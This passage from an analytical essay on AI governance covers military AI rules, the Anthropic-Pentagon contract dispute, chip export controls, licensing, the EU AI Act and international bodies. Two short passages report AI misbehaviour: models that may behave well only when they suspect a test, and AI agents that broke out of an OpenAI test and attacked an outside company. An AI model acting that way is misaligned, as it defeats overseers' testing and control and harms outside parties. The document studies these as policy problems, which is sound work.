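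Horowitz and Scharre's most developed idea is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 accord. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each send an armed, uncrewed patrol vessel into disputed waters. The vessels are four nautical miles apart and heading straight for each other at 20 knots, so they will meet in six minutes. An agreement could work as follows, with invented distances and speeds:

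1. Days earlier, each government tells the other where its autonomous vessels will patrol.
2. When the vessels come within range, each broadcasts a radio signal that identifies it as autonomous and armed.
3. At two miles, both must slow to five knots and turn to starboard, as ordinary ships do when they meet head-on. If both slow down, it would take them 12 minutes to cover the remaining distance instead of three.
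4. B's vessel has a faulty sensor and keeps coming at full speed. A's vessel sends an agreed warning and turns away. It may not aim its gun at B's vessel or fire first.
5. A's duty officer calls B's on a hotline. B's officer confirms the fault and stops the vessel or, if the radio link has failed, says so.
6. The two navies compare recordings at their next regular meeting and adjust the rules if necessary.

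Without an agreement, A's software might take the faulty vessel for an attacker and open fire.

The rule in step 4, which Horowitz and Scharre call a "shoot-second posture", is attractive because it gives both sides a reason to obey: such a vessel fires only on those who fire at it first. But the rule depends on software that can tell when somebody has fired. Suppose each vessel mistakes something harmless for gunfire once in 10,000 encounters, and the two fleets meet 1,000 times a year. With two vessels in each encounter, that makes 2 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 false alarms a year, or an accidental exchange of fire about every five years. The hotline would then have to keep that exchange from escalating.

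A more serious problem is that a side that waits to be fired on may lose. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats full of explosives, and a vessel that waits for such a boat to attack will not get a chance to fire back. Horowitz and Scharre themselves give the example of submarines in the First World War. The rules of naval warfare required a submarine to surface before it seized a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack, and governments abandoned the rules. An incidents agreement is therefore much more promising for peacetime patrols than for war.

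### Political declarations

A political declaration is a public promise with no legal force. The United States launched the main one on military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. Perry World House's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* (2025) traces it to conversations that grew out of the centre's own research. Governments that endorse the declaration promise, among other things, to review their weapons' legality, train the people who use AI, test systems throughout their working lives, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

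By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. It committed the Pentagon to little beyond what the Pentagon was already doing, which made it easy for the United States to sponsor and gave other armies a model to copy. It also depended on continued American interest. Trump's June 2026 memorandum sets out American policy on military AI at length but does not mention the declaration.

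The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have followed a similar course. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. In Seoul the following year, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

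Declarations can still help inside a government, because an official who wants more testing can point to a promise ministers have made. But by the end of 2026, they restrained the two countries with the most advanced military AI less than they had in 2023.

### Bans on particular uses

Some scholars and legislators would rather ban a few specific uses than regulate all military AI. Nuclear launch is usually the first use they propose to ban. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle in 2024.

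Horowitz and Scharre point out that such a ban might make a nervous government quicker to fire. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. A government with such a system has less reason to launch at the first ambiguous warning, because it knows that retaliation will follow anyway.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that countries should be less likely to take dangerous risks with nuclear AI the more confident they are that their weapons would survive an attack. So the ban is easiest to keep for the United States, which has many of its warheads on submarines, and hardest for a state with a small arsenal that an enemy might destroy on the ground. I think the ban is still worth having, because a false alarm in an automated system could start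 the war the system was built to deter. But the governments whose compliance matters most also have the most reason to break it.

Little American law governs the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions. Congress endorsed human control in a 2024 defence law, but only as a statement of policy. Guidance issued under Biden forbade agencies to take humans out of nuclear launch decisions, and Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security along with its associated guidance. The Senate committee's draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a separate bill that would prohibit three military uses of AI, the first being nuclear launch.

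None of this addresses Erskine and Miller's worry about leaders relying on AI-filtered information. The Senate committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have agreed on no definitions and no way to hold one another to account. He wants a binding commitment, regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automatic "firebreaks" that block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. He also wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That last proposal has little to do with AI, but it might help most, because people with more time are better able to question AI output.

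### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons would legally bind its members. States have discussed one for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The laser ban, adopted in 1995, is an encouraging precedent because states agreed on it before anyone had used such lasers widely in war.

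News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that many drones are not autonomous and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. This makes it hard to apply the law of war, which requires attackers to spare civilians and weigh the expected harm to them.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group agreed by consensus on a list of elements for a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In October, 163 states voted for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous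 weapons* (2026).

The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 November. Human rights groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The Red Cross wanted to ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people. After talks that ran through the night, the members agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Citing The Guardian, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reports that Russia dragged out the negotiations and that the United States also opposed binding rules. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block what the rest want. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement" because the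 path to a binding treaty remains open (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already covers these weapons, and that precise machines could spare civilians whom frightened soldiers would kill. The first point is true, but existing law does not settle how much a human must decide. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in 2025, while NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The difference matters in practice because a commander who studies the map, sets a time limit and releases 50 drones has exercised judgement, but has no control once the drones lose radio contact.

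Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as other groups of states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The landmine treaty has more than 160 members and made the weapon much less acceptable, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would probably also change what most countries consider acceptable, but have the least effect in places where war is most likely.

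### Checking software that nobody can see

Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a human approves its targets. An engineer could remove the need for approval with an overnight update, then restore it before an inspection. A state also has good reasons to keep inspectors away from the code, since an enemy who reads it can learn how to fool the weapon. Lawfare adds that general-purpose technology leaves little evidence of what its owner intends, which makes lying easier.

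One option is to write rules about how autonomous systems behave. Other navies can see whether a vessel slows down at two miles without knowing what is in its code, and this is a large part of the appeal of an incidents agreement. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that states mark their autonomous systems with lights, paint or radio signals. Marks help only if states have good reason to use them truthfully, and a mark that everyone trusts but some misunderstand could be more dangerous than no mark.

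Another proposal is to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries record each attack, including video and the operator's command, and use a mathematical procedure to turn the record into a short code. A military would give an international body only the code, so it could keep most of its records secret. If it were later accused of letting a machine choose the target, it could defend itself by handing over the full record, and inspectors would run the same procedure. If anyone had changed even one second of the video, the codes would not match.

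The scheme cannot show that the operator thought before pressing the button, so it would not detect automation bias. An army might also fail to register its worst attacks. Inspectors could catch some of these omissions by comparing the register with satellite images of craters, but this would be slow during a war.

States can also make commitments that need little verification. A government that wants human control over its nuclear weapons for its own reasons loses little if a rival cheats. Verification matters most where cheating would bring a military advantage, as with autonomous drones in a major war, but the proposed solutions are weakest in those cases.

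### The Anthropic dispute and company contracts

While governments argued about rules, Anthropic tried to set two of its own by supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. A company can back up such terms by training its model to refuse requests that violate them. The terms don't need legislation, and they also apply to secret projects that legislators may never hear about.

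Hegseth's January order required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against it. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses to keep out suppliers with links to hostile states. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but maintained that its contract contained similar limits.

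The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company asked for a new hearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

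Trump had meanwhile turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. His June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable, degrade, secretly alter or prevent the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) treats this as an order to drop any AI company that wants to limit how the government uses its products. The memorandum is somewhat narrower, because a company can object to a use in a contract without having the technical means to stop it. Even so, cautious suppliers will probably avoid making such objections.

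Several arguments support the government's side of the dispute. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army cannot plan an operation around software that may refuse an order partway through. A company powerful enough to impose good limits on an army could also impose bad ones. But a rule allowing "any lawful use" protects only as much as the law does, and no American statute bans fully autonomous weapons.

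Contracts work as a governance tool only while the customer needs the supplier more than it minds the conditions. The Pentagon had other suppliers and could do far more to punish a refusal than take its business elsewhere. Companies can also drop voluntary limits when their strategy changes, and the public may not find out until later. Erskine and Miller recount that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and that Google removed its promise not to build weapons in February 2025. Meta formally kept its ban while letting defence partners adapt its models under looser terms.

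Anthropic's refusal brought its two limits to the attention of Congress, where several senators introduced bills on military AI within months. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons and a way to stop them, which is part of what Anthropic had asked for, but it is less specific about surveillance than the rival proposals. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House passed its own version of the bill in July, while the full Senate had not taken up the committee's draft. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, both bills lapse and a new Congress, with Democratic majorities, will have to start again.

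## Controls on chips and developers, and international institutions

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what a military may do with a model that already exists. Governments can also step in earlier by deciding who gets chips, who may release a model, and what a developer has to prove first. People with different fears support these tools. For example, an official who wants the United States to stay ahead of China and a researcher who wants both countries to slow down might both support the same limit on chip exports.

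### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022 companies have needed a US licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China, and similar rules cover the machines that make them. The controls have force because few companies can design or make these chips and machines. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits. All three rely on American technology, so the US government claims authority over chips made abroad as well.

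Most American supporters of the controls want to preserve their country's lead. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, then estimated that three million H200s sold under this looser policy would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies also got around the limits on buying AI chips by renting computing time from data centres in Southeast Asia, which could buy the chips legally. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of the chips.

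In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. Suppose a Malaysian data centre bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Beijing company's subsidiary. The operator would need a licence, even though the chips arrived legally.

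The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that export rules did not cover computing power sold as a service, and that it had asked Congress for a new law on remote access. A judge may ask why BIS wanted the law if it already had the power. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about it.

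### How far behind Huawei is

Opponents of export controls argue that the controls push China to make its own chips, so the United States loses both sales and influence. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is the obvious company to look at to test this argument.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size and number of a building's cooling units indicate how much power its chips can draw. Cottier and Bye measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite pictures, looked for moving fans and water vapour to see which buildings were running, and used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably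 inside.

Horinger has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does roughly 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has only between 3% and 12% of that site's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Horinger will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

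Comparing two buildings could mislead if China had many more of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare total output instead. They expect Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Because each top Huawei chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's, they expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They think Huawei will stay about four years behind until 2030.

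Huawei is adapting by making bigger chips, which cost more and have more defects, and by designing them for less precise arithmetic, which AI models tolerate well. To compensate for its weaker chips, it also plans to wire 8,192 of them into a single system, where Nvidia links 72 in a rack. It hopes to stack circuits on top of one another by 2030, though Nvidia will reportedly do this in 2028. Memory is another bottleneck. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-speed memory as China could supply it with in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

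Chinese developers have adapted their software too. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, they process many users' requests together and split the work of answering between groups of chips. The firm also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek still answered most requests on Western hardware. Huawei's 2026 chips have arrived since then, so the share of requests answered on Chinese hardware has probably grown.

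Epoch AI's researchers attribute Huawei's lag to the export controls. The controls clearly contribute to it, because Huawei's manufacturer cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits. But Chinese chipmakers were already years behind TSMC before 2022, and nobody knows how quickly they would have caught up with unrestricted access to the machines.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that China already had enough computing power for the most advanced AI because it could use four or ten times as many chips. He had an interest in selling to China. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that the chips China makes in such quantities mostly go into cars and washing machines and cannot train a large model. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China had computing power equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s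 that spring, and Colossus 2 alone now has about two-fifths of that amount.

Yet Chinese models are much closer to American ones than these figures suggest. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China states that in September an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Chinese developers have efficient training methods, rented chips and, according to the report, answers harvested from American models through fake accounts. So the controls have limited China's computing power far more than the capabilities of its best models. Computing power still determines how many people a country can serve with its models and how many experiments its researchers can run.

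### Using the same controls to slow AI down

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has proposed keeping China's total AI computing power below 10% of the American level to preserve a US lead. Many alignment researchers like chip controls for another reason. If governments ever agreed to limit the training of advanced models, they would need something to count. Chips can be counted, unlike ideas or code, because they are physical objects made in very few factories.

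Enforcing a slowdown would take much the same methods as tracking a rival. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests satellite pictures as one of several ways to check compliance with a future AI agreement. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger gives an idea of how well this might work. If a treaty capped each site at the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, compliance there would be easy to check, but if the cap were 100,000, the pictures could not show whether Huawei was complying, because that number falls within the estimate's range. The pictures also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out would require inspectors inside the site or chips that report their own use.

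The two aims conflict in negotiations with China. Someone who wants a slowdown might offer China more chips in return for inspections, but someone who wants a lead would refuse because the policy is meant to preserve that lead. Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* listed export controls among the causes of damaged trust between the great powers, and Beijing is unlikely to let inspectors count its chips for a government that is trying to limit them.

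A lead could still make caution easier. In the race model, a state that is sure to win loses nothing by taking its time. But a state that is behind may decide that it can't be careful and still catch up, and American officials have so far mostly treated their lead as a reason to keep going.

### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

Export controls do nothing about a model that a Chinese company gives away, and American businesses have taken up these models quickly. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, in August 2026. That figure could be too low because OpenRouter misses companies that run a model on their own computers, or too high because it misses those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

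Price explains much of this, since an American model can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Companies can also adapt an open model to their own needs. Cursor, a maker of programming software, built its coding model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the three companies the House committees examined used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

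The chairmen of the two committees, both Republicans, compare this to telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An AI model is harder to trace than a radio mast because a company can adapt the model, rename it and sell it inside another product.

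Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. The government would ban Chinese models from its own systems and from work on federal contracts, and remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. An order made public in October had already banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* adds that the committees want a national effort to build American open-weight models, with public computing power. It also reports that Cursor told the committees it might phase out Chinese models.

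A complete ban on Chinese AI models would be difficult. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out that anyone can download these models, so a ban could violate the constitutional protection of free speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought the government might also worry about harming start-ups. Both suggested rules for federal suppliers instead, and the November report mostly takes that approach.

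Uren finds the report's security case vague. The report warns that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but they might miss problems in any AI model. DoorDash, one of the three companies, also already treats its models' output as untrusted. Uren takes the economic danger more seriously. If American companies come to depend on cheap Chinese models, Chinese developers could later raise prices or change the terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separately.

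Uren supports the proposal for American open models, which would address dependence on China. It would not reduce misuse and could increase it. The House report warns that someone with a few thousand dollars of computing power can strip the safeguards from an open model, and this applies equally to American models. In the report's own example, hackers who broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in the autumn reportedly used a Chinese attack tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule for American federal contractors would not have stopped them. Someone who fears misuse would want to restrict the release of the most dangerous open models, wherever they come from, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it.

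### State testing and licences

Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show an official body that its model met certain standards before releasing it, and perhaps before training it. The government could then block the release of a dangerous model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included one in their plan for an AI law. Many alignment researchers and scholars of regulation favour licences because they do not trust companies to keep to voluntary thresholds.

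Britain has state testing of advanced models but does not require licences. The UK AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement and cannot forbid a release. Companies have less reason to hide things from the testers when testing is voluntary, but a company with something serious to hide can refuse to take part.

The usual objection to licences is that they protect large companies from small ones. If an application cost $20 million (an invented figure), it would add 2% to the costs of a developer spending $1 billion on a model and 40% to those of one spending $50 million. Supporters reply that the law can exempt smaller models, and that a company able to train the most advanced ones is not small. This is a good answer as long as larger models are more dangerous, but it gets weaker as cheaper models catch up, as Zhipu's did in only five months.

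Licensing is also difficult because nobody yet knows how to test a model reliably for bad aims. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, as Anthropic's newer ones may have done in the British exercises, it might receive a licence and still behave badly after release. This is a reason for licences to require monitoring, security and incident reports after release as well.

Licences also give power to whoever grants them. China makes companies register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public, and the required checks cover political content as well as safety. The US government, which declared Anthropic a security risk during a contract dispute, might also be tempted to delay licensing the company. An independent agency that has to publish its reasons, with a right of appeal to the courts, would reduce this danger. American courts have so far split over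 Anthropic's case, so the protection is only partial.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, relies more on rules for particular uses than on licences. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. For high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides on welfare claims, it requires risk management, good data, records and human oversight. The developer usually checks its own compliance before selling the system.

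General-purpose models have their own rules. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common approximation for the amount is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the line. With 70 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, it would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below. Developers of models above the line, including those who give their models away, have to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

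The Act gives both groups in this debate something they asked for. The high-risk rules deal with discrimination and unaccountable officials, which concern many social scientists. The code of practice for the largest models, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks developers must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

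The EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act therefore does not cover software that picks targets for an army, but it applies if a police force starts using the same software to find suspects. The exclusion made the law possible, since governments were unlikely to let the EU inspect their weapons, but it leaves the uses that worry security scholars most outside Europe's main AI law.

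The rules take effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission can enforce those duties from August 2026. Under the original law, the rules for most high-risk uses were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards companies need were not ready.

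Businesses complain that the Act makes it harder for Europe to catch up with America and China. Its defenders reply that one law is easier to follow than 27 national ones, and that trust in AI will help it spread, which matters more than inventing it according to Ding's theory. Supporters of the delay can point out that companies could not have complied with standards that did not exist, while critics can point out that citizens went without protection while committees wrote them.

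### Proposals for international bodies

A law in one jurisdiction does little about a model trained in another. A 2024 article in the *Annual Review of Political Science* recommended two parallel tracks, one global and one for a coalition of open societies. It concluded that "AI safety is AI governance", and that engineers and humanities scholars have to work on it together. A technical fix is indeed of little use if companies have no reason to adopt it. But the slogan goes too far if it means that good institutions are enough, because no agency can require an alignment method that nobody has invented.

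*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, including Dafoe, Trager and Bengio, compared four kinds of body.

| Proposed body | Task | Model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence for governments | The UN's climate panel | The science is unsettled, and politics can intrude |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help states to meet them and perhaps check that they do | The International Atomic Energy Agency | AI changes faster than treaties, and leading states may stay out |
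| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | It could spread dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | The particle physics laboratory CERN | It needs access to companies' models and could take researchers away from them |

A government in Africa that fears being left behind would benefit most from the collaborative, while someone who fears losing control of AI would want the safety project and the governance organisation. Combining these bodies would be risky, because an institution that distributes advanced AI has to decide which members it can trust with it.

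In the same year, Trager and another group of colleagues worked out how a governance organisation could get states to comply. Their *International Governance of Civilian AI* proposes that the organisation certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies. Members would first agree on minimum standards, and the organisation would check whether each country had the laws and inspectors to apply them. Members would then refuse to import goods that contain AI or were made with it from countries without a certificate. They could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Export controls would then serve a third purpose, which is to reward any country that meets the standard, including a rival.

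Civil aviation works in a similar way. An international organisation audits countries' safety oversight, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fall short. Governments accept this because they want their airlines to fly to America. The AI scheme would need to offer access to an equally attractive market, and it would have little influence over the United States or China if either stayed out. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a company had used uncertified AI to design a shirt or write an invoice. Chips are easier to stop at a border, so the chip controls look more practical than the ban on goods. Like the EU's law, the scheme covers only civilian AI, so a government could train a dangerous model in a military programme and keep its certificate.

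### The UN panel and dialogue

The United Nations now has something close to the commission in the table's first row. dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) traces it to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, although the United States voted against the appointments.

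The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the first dialogue opened in Geneva. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the economy to human rights and child safety. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear.

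The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) argues that the panel needs enough independence to be credible and enough political support for anybody to act on its findings. Governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the results hard for them to disown. The AI panel has moved much faster, issuing a brief in September on AI agents that had broken out of an OpenAI test and attacked an outside company over the summer. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the panel's conclusion that the usual way of building safeguards may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

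The panel's members do not all talk about risk in the same way. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026), one member, Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind, says that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, one of the two chairs, wants to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree. That would be useful, because people who argue about AI often mix the two.

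Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make rules. Also in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. They called on governments to explore creating an institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when AI crosses a dangerous threshold. This is roughly the governance organisation that Ho and colleagues describe. The United States is unlikely to join while Trump opposes "globalist regulation", though his talks with Xi cover some of the same issues. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) advises the dialogue's new chairs to use the panel's findings to guide their planning of the second meeting.

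### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed relying on threats instead of an institution. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who had urged Trump to win "the AI War" two months earlier. They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a state that loses control of it could endanger everyone. On these assumptions, rivals have good reason to stop any state that gets close.

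Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state sought an AI monopoly, a rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly damage the model's training through a cyberattack, move on to open attacks on power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government expected this, none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want tight control of chips and model weights, to keep both from terrorists, and more chip manufacturing in the United States.

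The proposal appeals to people who want very different things. If it worked, it would restrain a reckless race, as many alignment researchers hope. It would also give the United States and China a reason to attack each other's data centres.

Security scholars doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organisation that worked on nuclear strategy in the Cold War, criticised it within weeks. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everybody can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the dangerous event, based on a guess about what a rival is about to achieve. An attack on a data centre inside a nuclear-armed country might also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

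The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold concentrated on the guess. A missile launch is visible from space, but progress towards superintelligence is not, and DeepSeek's success with modest resources showed that the number of chips can be a poor guide. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival really is close. Spies would notice 80% of the time if it were, and would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then:

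(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

All these numbers are invented, but with them a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about seven times in ten.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds, and that governments can reduce the uncertainty by talking to each other and watching the largest projects closely. They are right about the Cold War, when neither side knew exactly what would make the other use nuclear weapons. But each side could count the other's missiles, and both had reasons to let some be seen. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide its work. It would bury its data centres or split the work among many smaller ones, leaving its rivals even less sure how close it was.

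## What surveys of experts show about the disagreement

Unlike books and essays by individual scholars, surveys can show how common a view is, if enough of the right people answer and all of them understand the questions in the same way. Two surveys published in 2026 covered AI risk in detail, one of American national security practitioners and the other of AI risk specialists from 37 countries. Neither directly compares social scientists with alignment researchers, but many respondents worried about misuse, weak institutions and loss of control together.

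### What security practitioners fear

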